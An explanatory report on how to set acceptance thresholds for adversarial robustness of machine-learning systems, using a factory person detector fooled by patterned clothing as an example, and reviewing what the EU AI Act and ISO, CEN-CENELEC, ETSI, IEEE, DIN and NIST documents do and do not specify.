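# Setting acceptance thresholds for adversarial robustness when AI standards give none

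## What an acceptance threshold for adversarial robustness consists of

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An acceptance threshold is a value, fixed before testing, that a measured result must meet for the system to pass. General standards for AI robustness tend to require a threshold but let developers choose its value. A complete threshold specifies what the attacker may do, how often the attack may succeed, and how much confidence the test must give. Many published figures cover only how often the attack may succeed.

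### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, from image recognition, a change too slight for a person to notice makes the model assign the picture to a different class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces demonstrations on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such alterations. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the output towards the error, make that change, and repeat. An attacker without a copy can query the model and use the outputs to find an alteration, or compute one on a similar model, since alterations often carry over.

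The alteration can also be a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that cause a vision system to misread road signs. They also report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the images, without computing the alterations. Somebody setting a threshold should consider attackers who make such simple edits as well as those who compute their alterations.

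### A person detector that stops a machine

For example, a robot arm in a factory uses a neural network to detect people in camera images of the area around it, and stops when someone comes too close. An independent backup monitor, which doesn't use machine learning, looks for movement and can stop the arm on its own. Some workers want the arm to keep running while they are near it, and occasionally one tries to get past the detector by wearing clothing with a printed pattern.

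Systems much like this exist. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, built one at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, with three ceiling cameras that record colour and depth. Their detector has to distinguish people from automated guided vehicles, because the arm may keep working beside a vehicle. A conventional motion detector is the fallback for people the network misses. The institute's project page, *PROTECT*, describes three zones. The arm runs at full speed while a person is in the outermost zone, slows if they enter the second and stops if they enter the third. A different design, described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), has already run in a factory. Its neural network uses three-dimensional sensor data to estimate how much of each zone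 is occupied. The robot stops if occupancy exceeds 0.1% in the inner zone, and slows to 70% of normal speed if it exceeds 0.1% only in the outer zone. Its developers call the system a research prototype and do not claim safety certification.

The independent monitor helps against a printed pattern, since a pattern computed to fool a neural network has no particular effect on software that only detects movement. It helps less if the wearer is almost still, as a worker bent over a jammed part may be.

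Workers' motives for defeating machine safeguards are well documented. The German Social Accident Insurance, DGUV, asked 839 people, most of them safety professionals, how often it happens. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the average estimate was 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. Respondents most often said that workers did it for fault clearance (63.3%), setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). An earlier study, DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, similarly reports that the devices slow the work down and that workers want to watch the process. These are estimates from volunteers, many of whom DGUV reached through trade fairs and social media, and they concern fences, interlocked doors and light barriers. They are not evidence that anyone has worn an adversarial pattern at work. The most popular remedy, chosen by 72.4% of respondents,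 was "intelligent safeguards", a group that includes cameras able to recognise people, which such a pattern might defeat.

### What the attacker may do

Security researchers call the description of the attacker a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the person detector, the goal that matters is hiding a person from it. A pattern that makes the detector report people who are not there only stops the machine needlessly, which costs money but injures nobody.

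The attacker's capabilities need a limit, because an attacker who may change anything will always succeed. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change to the input that the attacker is assumed to make, often written as ε (epsilon). If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, the attacker may use any x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, uses a budget of 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for larger photographs. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

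A worker wearing a printed shirt changes one patch of the image completely and leaves the rest alone, rather than shifting every pixel by 3%, so the natural budget is the size of the pattern. How to choose that size belongs in the attack specification, but the effect of size on the result is easy to show.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a person detector with a defence that caps unusually strong signals inside the network. They scored it by average precision, which measures both finding people and avoiding false alarms, with 100% being perfect. With a square patch whose side was a fifth of the diagonal of the box around the person, the defended detector scored above 53% against every patch they tried, while the undefended one scored 37.3%. When they made the patch's sides one and a half times as long, the two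 detectors no longer differed significantly under the strongest attack. An acceptance rule requiring the defended detector to outperform the undefended one would pass it at the first patch size and fail it at the second.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much. The patch that eliminated the benefit was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Against patches computed without that knowledge, the defended detector stayed above 60% even at the larger sizes. The choice of attack method can change the result even more. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2% for its clothing pattern against a range of person detectors, and 12.6% for an older printed patch. A success rate is therefore almost uninformative unless it is reported with the attack that produced it.

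### How often the attack may succeed

The literature mostly uses two measures. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still handles correctly under attack within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack causes an error, counting only inputs that the model handles correctly without an attack. A tester also needs the clean accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model handles correctly without an attack, to convert one measure into the other.

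Take 1,000 test images, a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 76%. The model gets 950 images right without an attack and 760 with one. The attack has spoiled 190 of the 950 correct answers that were there to spoil, so

attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy) = 1 − 76/95 = 20%.

The same test can yield other percentages that look much alike.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
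|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 190 of 950 | 20% |
| Fall in accuracy | 95% − 76% | 19 percentage points |
| Error rate under attack | 240 of 1,000 | 24% |

All three readings are in use. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a software library that tests models under attack, distinguishes "robust" performance, measured over all samples, from "adversarial" performance, measured only over those the model got right before the attack. In the example these are 76% and 80%. Zhang and colleagues use "attack success rate" for a share of all test images, which corresponds to the 24% in the last row. Under a purchase contract that allowed "at most 22%", this model would pass on two of the readings and fail on the third, so a threshold has to state its denominator.

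The conversion assumes that an image the model already got wrong still counts as wrong under attack. If the tester scores only the attacked images, a few that the model originally got wrong may flip to the right answer by luck, and the formula then gives too low a result. Comparing each image's result before and after the attack avoids this problem. The formula also doesn't work for average precision, which is not a share of inputs. For the factory detector, a sensible measure is the share of people detected in ordinary clothing whom it misses when they wear the pattern.

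A low attack success rate can also hide a poor model. A model with 50% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of only 10%, because the rate counts only inputs the model got right before the attack. This is a practical concern for person detectors. On a test set that included deliberately hard cases, such as people hidden behind boxes, the detector of Kurzidem and colleagues missed 1,897 of 7,532 people without any attack. An attack success rate on that set would cover only the 5,635 people it detected and would exclude the 1,897 it missed. A limit on successful attacks therefore needs a separate limit on ordinary misses.

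A threshold also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the detector produced no sufficiently confident box that overlapped the person well enough. But a misplaced box could still stop a robot arm, and missing a person in one image may not matter if the detector finds them in the next. The event that matters to the factory is a person reaching the danger zone while the arm keeps moving, which happens less often than a miss in a single image.

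### How much confidence the test must give

A measured success rate is an estimate, and it can be wrong for two unrelated reasons.

Chance is one reason a measured success rate can differ from the true rate. If a tester makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 failed attempts, the figure drops to about 0.3%. These figures apply only if the attempts are independent, and frames from the same video are not. Zhang and colleagues filmed two people turning in circles in the printed clothes and took evenly spaced frames from the videos. Taking more frames would have covered the viewing angles more finely without increasing the number of wearers tested.

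The other reason is that the tester may not have found the best attack. Robust accuracy covers every change within the budget, and nobody can check them all for a realistic network. Testers run attacks instead, and Croce and colleagues point out that the resulting measurement is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A weak or badly tuned attack makes the model look more robust than it is, and testing more images does not fix this. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters the output for a given input. The share of inputs with both this guarantee and a correct output gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, though often a very pessimistic one.

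So the third part of a threshold has to set a statistical confidence level and a minimum attacker effort. For the factory detector, the full threshold would read roughly like this: The attack success rate per person stays below a stated value against a printed pattern of up to a stated size, made by someone with stated knowledge of the system. A test with stated attacks and a stated number of wearers supports this at a stated confidence level.

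### Test methods, requirements and thresholds

A standard is a document in which a recognised body records agreed rules or methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Some standards are horizontal and apply to AI systems in every sector, while others cover one field, such as machinery, cars or medical devices. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard, which is a type of European standard, in its Official Journal, those who follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. In EU law on AI, this presumption matters mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service.

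A standard may provide a test method, require users to set a threshold, or set the threshold itself, and readers easily confuse these. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, does the first two. Its method measures how often a neural network misclassifies inputs under a fixed maximum perturbation, and it names some attacks to use. Under its requirement, a threshold "shall be determined ahead of the assessment", in light of the task, the use and existing good practice. It gives no figure for the perturbation or the error rate. In June 2026 ISO still listed the document as under development. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, because they think it depends too much on the application.

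Kurzidem and colleagues faced the same gap from the developer's side. Their first requirement for the detector was a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people, which gives no number to test against. They took a number from machinery safety, where engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. The related safety integrity levels (SIL) are four such grades, each with a range of tolerable dangerous failure rates and a set of required development measures.

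Elsewhere, the same paper gives a sample requirement that does pair a budget with a rate. If the changes to a clear image add up to less than 0.001, the model may produce no more than 0.01% new errors. This threshold is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the noise is random or the worst an attacker could find, and it sets no confidence level. At 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials with no new errors to support a rate of 0.01%.

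A developer who picks such numbers without a standard has to justify them, usually with an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the factory detector, the developer would have to connect the pattern size, the success rate and the test results to the claim that the arm will not injure anyone, and state how much of that claim depends on the independent monitor.

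## What the standards require and where they stop

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life cycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a provider may achieve with a backup or fail-safe. They must also withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, so customers should be able to see whatever level the provider chose.

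Neither article gives a level. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, and that it acknowledges the lack of agreed ways to measure robustness. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The maker of the factory detector should check the product rules, since they concern AI used as a safety component.

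### The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

Among the horizontal standards with publicly readable text, the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers thresholds in the most detail. It is a 16-page methodology for assessing neural networks with statistical methods. ISO's national members finished voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, but its wording may still change. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and some of the passages below are only recommendations.

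ISO's draft requires the developer to specify and document the robustness objectives, and the metrics for measuring them, before building the model. The developer must also set thresholds and justify each choice in the documentation. If there is no threshold at this stage, the developer must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation".

That fallback is convenient but risky. Suppose the first trained version of the factory detector misses 12% of people wearing the pattern. A developer who then sets the limit at 15% has almost guaranteed that the detector will pass, but has based the limit on the model's performance, whether or not the factory can tolerate that many misses. The draft doesn't rule this out, as long as the developer documents a justification.

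One overall threshold is usually not enough. The developer must test each part of the intended domain against its own threshold, and must test perturbations separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. For the detector, that might mean testing standing and crouching workers, in bright and dim light, with and without the pattern. If crouching workers make up a tenth of the test cases, and the pattern hides a fifth of them but nobody else, the overall failure rate is only 2% even though the rate for crouching workers is 20%. The higher rate matters because a worker clearing a jammed part may well be crouching.

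The developer must also document how they obtained the test data and why they chose it. The draft includes a type of data that suits the factory well, pairs that differ only in the condition under test. The same person walks the same route twice, first in ordinary clothing and then in the patterned shirt, so the pattern is the most likely cause of any difference in the result.

After release, the developer must collect data from actual use and check the system against the same thresholds, at regular intervals that depend on the risk. The draft also recommends a check when deployment changes the network's arithmetic, for example when engineers compress it to run on a chip inside a camera.

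Robustness can also come from the system around the network. The draft allows for systems that recognise an unusual input and hand control to an operator, in which case the test can measure how reliably they recognise such inputs. A factory could similarly stop the arm whenever the camera picks up a suspicious pattern.

### Three measures that need a threshold

The draft requires the developer to set a threshold before the assessment. This rule applies to the performance drop, the share of failed tests and the critical probability, but the draft gives no figure for any of them.

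The performance drop is the difference between a system's results under expected and unexpected conditions. The system passes if the drop is smaller than the threshold. The draft gives testing with adversarial examples as one application.

A poor system can meet a limit set only on the drop in detection rate, or only on the attack success rate. If the limit is a drop of 10 percentage points, a detector that finds 75% of people in ordinary clothing and 70% of people wearing the pattern passes. A detector that finds 98% and 87% fails, even though it misses only 13% of the pattern wearers, compared with 30% for the first.

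The draft is also unclear about which conditions count as unexpected. Its decision rule compares data from inside the system's intended domain with data from outside it, but another clause treats adversarial robustness as a property within the domain. A developer who applies the performance drop to attacks therefore has to state which data set is the baseline and which is attacked.

The share of failed tests suits a threat that the developer understands well enough to reproduce. The developer designs a test for the threat, applies it to many cases and counts the failures. In one example from the draft, the developer randomly swaps neighbouring letters in a text and checks whether the output changes. In the factory, a person in a patterned shirt could walk towards the arm, and the system would fail the test if the arm kept moving. Of the three measures, this is the closest to an attack success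 rate.

Some of these tests count a failure only when the change alters the output, so the developer doesn't have to label the data with correct answers. But a detector that misses a worker both in ordinary clothing and in the patterned shirt passes such a test. The developer can avoid this by counting missed people instead of changed outputs.

The pass rule uses the measured failure rate without allowing for chance, so a developer who wants the threshold to apply to the true rate has to add a confidence requirement.

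The critical probability is a limit on the chance that the network violates a stated property, such as giving the same output for slightly noisy versions of an image. Testers estimate this chance by sampling, but simple sampling is impractical for rare failures because a one-in-a-million failure appears about once in a million samples. The draft therefore mentions multi-level splitting, in which the tester defines a series of intermediate events, each closer to failure, and estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before. With six stages and a chance of 1 in 10 at each, the chance of failure is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, and several thousand samples can give a usable estimate.

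The critical probability depends on how the tester assumes disturbances occur, and an attacker doesn't choose patterns at random. Suppose one pattern in a billion hides a person from the detector. Random sampling would give a failure probability of one in a billion, but an attacker able to compute that pattern could succeed every time they wore it. A critical probability can therefore support a claim about sensor noise or dirt on the lens, but it shouldn't be used as an attack success rate.

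The same clause covers two measures of uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its predicted probabilities over the possible answers. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The draft treats low values of both as signs of robustness. This is doubtful for deliberate attacks, because an adversarial example can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

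### Two methods for comparing models

Two other methods in the draft produce numbers that a developer might be tempted to use as thresholds. One estimates a lower bound on the smallest change to the input that would alter the network's decision. It uses the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the network's output can change as the input moves away from a given image.

If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin m, and that margin can shrink by at most L for each unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than m/L can reverse the decision. With m = 0.6 and L = 12, the bound is 0.05. L is hard to find, so testers estimate it from samples with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with maximum values. If their estimate of L is too low, the bound comes out too high and the network looks more robust than it is.

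The other method measures the curvature of the geometric shape that a network's outputs form across many inputs. It assumes that a more robust network produces a simpler, less curved shape.

ISO's draft recommends using both methods to compare models and not "in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". A buyer could use them to help choose between two detectors, but a purchase contract that accepted any detector with an estimated bound of at least 0.05 would go against the recommendation.

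### The clause on adversarial robustness

The clause on measuring misclassification under a fixed maximum perturbation is only two sentences long. It suggests attacks including the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single computed step towards an error, and projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and keeps the result within the maximum perturbation. It also mentions "trace variation analysis", a technique from research on how neural networks work internally, but doesn't explain how this would produce an attack.

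The developer has to decide everything else. The clause doesn't specify a budget, a number of attack steps or what the attacker is assumed to know. It doesn't mention adaptive attacks, and the methods it names are optional. It also has no thresholding step, so the developer has to borrow one. The most natural choice is the step for the share of failed tests.

A developer could run the single-step attack with a tiny budget, report a low misclassification rate and still follow the clause. The main safeguards are elsewhere in the draft. The developer must justify the threshold, and should describe and justify the type and intensity of the perturbations. An assessor would have to rely on those passages to challenge a weak test.

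The draft's definition of adversarial examples refers to "slight perturbations", so it doesn't quite fit the factory attack, in which the pattern covers a worker's chest. The attack still belongs in the assessment, because the developer must identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness that can arise in use.

### The published parts of the ISO series

ISO has already published two other parts of the series. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, listed as ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives background on existing methods. It is a technical report, a type of document that sets no requirements, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim to comply with it.

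The European edition, from CEN-CENELEC (2023), covers statistical methods, formal methods and empirical methods such as field trials and benchmarks. Tamponi and colleagues consider it highly generic. They also call it a harmonised standard, but a document adopted in Europe has that legal effect only if the EU also cites it in the Official Journal.

The report also describes the "maximum stable space", the largest region around an input in which the output stays the same. A threshold could set a minimum size for this region instead of limiting the number of errors at a fixed perturbation budget.

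ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which analyse a network mathematically. The developer first has to specify how the network should behave. For each case, the analysis can prove that the network behaves that way, find a counterexample, or be inconclusive.

An acceptance rule has to deal with all three outcomes. Suppose a tester analyses 1,000 images that a model handles correctly. The tester proves that 600 are safe within the budget, finds counterexamples for 150 and reaches no conclusion on 250. The attack success rate for the strongest possible attacker is then between 15% and 40%, so the test doesn't establish whether the model meets a limit of 20%. Counting the inconclusive cases as failures is the cautious choice, and the developer should make that choice before the test.

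### The European drafts on risk, cybersecurity and robustness

CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate standards on risk management, cybersecurity and robustness to support the AI Act. The first two are now public drafts.

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, is the clearest about who sets the threshold. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has one process for setting criteria for residual risk (the risk left after the provider adds safeguards) and another for overall residual risk. An annex covers the evidence for the criteria. The policy for setting them falls under management responsibilities, so test engineers shouldn't choose them alone. The provider also needs a test plan, test reports and a risk management file.

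The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. For the factory, the provider would have to decide what probability of the arm injuring someone is acceptable, and then work back to a limit on the attack success rate. A limit on the attack success rate doesn't by itself satisfy a criterion stated in terms of injuries.

Under the draft's definition, reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so it can include a worker who dresses to defeat the detector. Given DGUV's surveys of defeated safeguards, a provider would find it hard to call such behaviour unforeseeable. Providers must also take into account the "state of the art", which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily including the latest experimental research. A provider therefore does not automatically have to match a record robust accuracy reported in a new paper.

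The cybersecurity draft prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more specific about attacks. It supports the part of Article 15 on deliberate manipulation and has separate clauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial attacks. Its testing clauses cover the choice of relevant attacks, test design and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. ISO's two sentences do not cover the attacker's knowledge.

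According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security goal. Clause 11.9 is headed "Acceptance criteria" and might set a pass mark, but its text isn't freely available. The public sample ends in the definitions, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, offers the full text from €149.80.

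The contents list shows clauses 11.7, 11.8, 11.9 and 12 all starting on page 39, so clause 11.9 can hardly be more than a few lines long. That is too short for a set of limits tailored to different attacks and systems, though it could contain a single number or a reference to limits elsewhere. The draft's introduction lets providers use alternative measures where a specific technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify this in the technical documentation. A general duty to set and document criteria would fit both the clause's length and this flexibility, but anyone relying on the draft should check the clause itself.

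The draft may also fit the factory example imperfectly, because it defines cybersecurity for AI in terms of "malicious third parties". A worker who wants to clear a jam without stopping the machine is not obviously malicious, and an employee may not count as a third party. A provider could avoid this argument by treating the patterned shirt as foreseeable misuse under the risk management draft, and the physical test would be much the same.

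Public consultation on both drafts has closed in Germany, on 15 July 2026 for the cybersecurity draft and, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), on 11 November 2026 for the other. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the consultation outcome is positive, the bodies can skip the formal vote and defer comments to the next version. If they do, a request for numerical limits would not affect the first published edition.

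In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards organisations work.

The robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, is at a much earlier stage. DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date and has no abstract or draft text. The first high-risk rules apply less than 16 months after that date, and the rules for regulated products apply just under two years after it.

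CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover robustness together with accuracy in Part 2 of the same series. By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Accuracy is now the subject of Part 4, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The project page for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has the old title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency. A non-binding robustness guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, also refers readers to Part 2 under its old title. A contract that cites prEN 18229-2 for robustness may therefore be citing a document on the wrong subject.

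### Documents from ETSI, IEEE, DIN and NIST

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published EN 304 223 on AI cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes baseline requirements that cover a system from design to end of life. EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but it was not among the harmonised standards published for the AI Act by October 2026. A baseline requirement to test a system's security would still not specify how well a particular model must perform.

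ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* describes many attack methods, including some for attackers with no knowledge of the model. Its chapter "Test adequacy criteria" includes coverage criteria based on activations, the signals inside the network. These help a tester judge whether the test inputs have exercised enough of the network's behaviour. A set of tests can meet them even if the model fails every test, so they are not acceptance thresholds, though readers could easily misread the heading that way.

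IEEE 3129-2023, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is closer to the factory example because it covers image recognition services. It specifies tests and indicators for ordinary image corruption and adversarial attacks. Its public abstract describes an assessment framework but mentions no grades or pass marks. The full standard may include them, so a developer of a vision system would need to check it before concluding that there is no threshold to adopt.

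DIN SPEC 92001-2 (DIN, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2020) sets robustness requirements for every phase of an AI module's life cycle. A developer could adopt it voluntarily, but because a temporary consortium wrote it, it carries less weight than a standard that has been through national consultation and voting.

NIST's adversarial machine learning report, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers shared terms for describing attacks and defences. It is voluntary, sets no requirements for a product and leaves the organisation using the system to decide how much risk to tolerate.

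The evidence that standards set no acceptance threshold is strongest for ISO/IEC 24029-3, which leaves every threshold to the developer, and for prEN 18228, whose scope excludes acceptable risk levels. For several of the other documents, only the full text would show whether they set one.

| Document | Status | What the developer must do or document | Who supplies the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted 2024; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | Achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity | Left to standards and, until they exist, the provider |
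| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft; voting closed April 2026 | Set thresholds before testing and justify them | Developer |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | Nothing; background only | Not applicable |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Specify the expected behaviour and analyse it formally | Developer specifies the behaviour; check full text for limits |
| prEN 18228 | Draft, May 2026 | Set criteria for acceptable risk; keep a risk management file | Provider |
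| prEN 18282 | Draft, May 2026 | Identify relevant attacks, test against them and document the results | Check clause 11.9 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Begun August 2026; no public draft | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Meet baseline security requirements | Check full text |
| IEEE 3129-2023 | Published 2023 | Test image recognition under corruption and attack | Check full text |
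| DIN SPEC 92001-2 | Published 2020 | Meet robustness requirements across the life cycle | Check full text |
| NIST adversarial machine learning report | Published 2025 | Nothing; voluntary guidance | Organisation using the system |

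## Who should set the number

Setting a threshold for the factory detector involves technical questions about what detectors can achieve against a stated pattern and how precisely a test can measure it. It also involves deciding how much risk the people near the arm should have to bear, which is a question of values.

Suppose tests show that the detector misses 8% of people who wear the pattern. The developer could reduce this to 3% by making the detector more sensitive, but the arm would then stop needlessly twice as often. If workers in patterned shirts approach the installed machines 50 times a year, the detector would miss about four approaches a year at the current setting and one or two at the more sensitive one. Engineers can measure or estimate all of these figures, but the figures don't determine whether four missed approaches a year is acceptable.

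### The provider

The provider knows the most about the detector, its weak spots, the behaviour of the independent monitor and the drawbacks of a stricter limit. It knows less about how often machines jam in a particular factory. It also has a commercial interest in a lenient limit, because a strict one can delay sales and cause needless stops that annoy customers.

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for compliance, so the provider must choose the threshold if nobody else has. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine how much freedom this leaves. They conclude that the "appropriate level" of robustness in Article 15 means "as resilient as possible" for accidental errors and faults. For deliberate attacks, the Act only requires systems to be "resilient", which they read as a slightly lower standard because providers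 have less control over attackers than over their own mistakes. In both cases, the provider must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

That rules out some choices without producing a number. A provider could hardly defend a limit of 30% if comparable detectors routinely achieved 5%.

Nolte and colleagues also warn that a model can look more robust under one metric than another, and that the Act lets the provider choose the accuracy metric. If a body set a percentage but let the provider pick the metric and the attack, the threshold would therefore constrain the provider very little.

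In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) propose tying the provider's choice to a risk analysis. They say engineers conventionally treat the likelihood of a failure as given. For a machine-learning model, they would have the risk analysis set a target for each likelihood. These targets become minimum performance requirements, which the model has to meet in a statistical test on fresh random samples from its intended domain. They want to make this test a compulsory core of the conformity assessment, much as medicines have to pass randomised trials. They complained that the 2023 draft of the AI Act demanded a lot of documentation but no "testable quality requirements".

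This would make it harder for a provider to set the threshold at whatever its model achieves. But it needs an addition to cover the patterned shirt, because random samples don't measure the risk from deliberate attacks, as Nessler and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves open who decides which risks are acceptable.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes how the certification company TÜV Austria applies the same approach. Developers take their initial thresholds from the business case and legal duties, then refine them through a risk analysis. Critical requirements can get a stricter statistical test, depending on the remaining risk "that the developers of the AI system are willing to bear". Developers are a questionable choice to answer the value question, because they risk lawsuits and lost sales while the workers risk injury.

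A provider's choice of threshold is more defensible if other people can see and contest it. Customers can find the tested level in the instructions for use, and the authorities that supervise products on the market can examine the justification, but workers may not see either.

### Committees for horizontal standards

A horizontal committee knows how to test AI systems, but it can't know how much harm a failure would do in every use. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want horizontal standards to define the tests and the evidence, and to leave "hooks" where sector profiles can add their own targets and acceptance criteria.

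*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, takes a similar view. According to the brief, standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, but they should still ensure that the thresholds providers choose are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". For robustness, standards should help providers define metrics that suit the system's use and risks, and should specify the test conditions. The brief represents its authors' views and not necessarily the Commission's. According to Tamponi and colleagues, JRC researchers have also called for guidance on how to set acceptable thresholds for different robustness methods.

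None of these authors asks a horizontal committee for one attack success rate that applies everywhere, but they disagree about how much help providers should get. The JRC wants standards that are both general and sufficiently prescriptive, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They argue that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies goes further. The Commission asks for verifiable specifications, testing procedures and at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them. It also allows for domain-specific specifications. On this reading, a standard that only tells providers to choose and justify a threshold doesn't meet the Commission's request.

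Committee members have interests too, usually through their employers. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations, reports that large companies dominate the committees. Major US technology and consulting firms often make up the majority, while small firms, academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time. The study's authors also have interests. Kilian runs an AI testing company, CertifAI, where Ebel also works, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm.

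Other critics question whether committees should make such decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law and other policy goals, though it calls its research inconclusive. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* warns that relying heavily on harmonised standards and internal assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors. These criticisms apply to a committee that decides how many missed workers are acceptable, but not to one that only specifies how to film a test or calculate a success rate.

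Who sets the number matters more when a standard is harmonised, because meeting the standard gives a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that it is then up to public authorities to disprove conformity. If a committee set a limit of 15% and the EU cited the standard, an authority that considered 15% too dangerous would have the burden of proof.

Opponents of a proposed threshold can comment through their national standards body during the public consultation, and the Commission assesses each standard before citing it. Kilian and colleagues say the EU's Court of Justice might later review the value judgements in a standard. The court held in its 2024 *Malamud* ruling that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have free access to them. A worker could therefore at least read the limit, although ISO and its sister organisation IEC have sued the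 Commission to protect their copyright.

### Committees for one sector

A sector committee can start from its members' shared knowledge of how people get hurt. Machine safety experts, for example, know how a moving machine arm injures a hand and why workers bypass safeguards.

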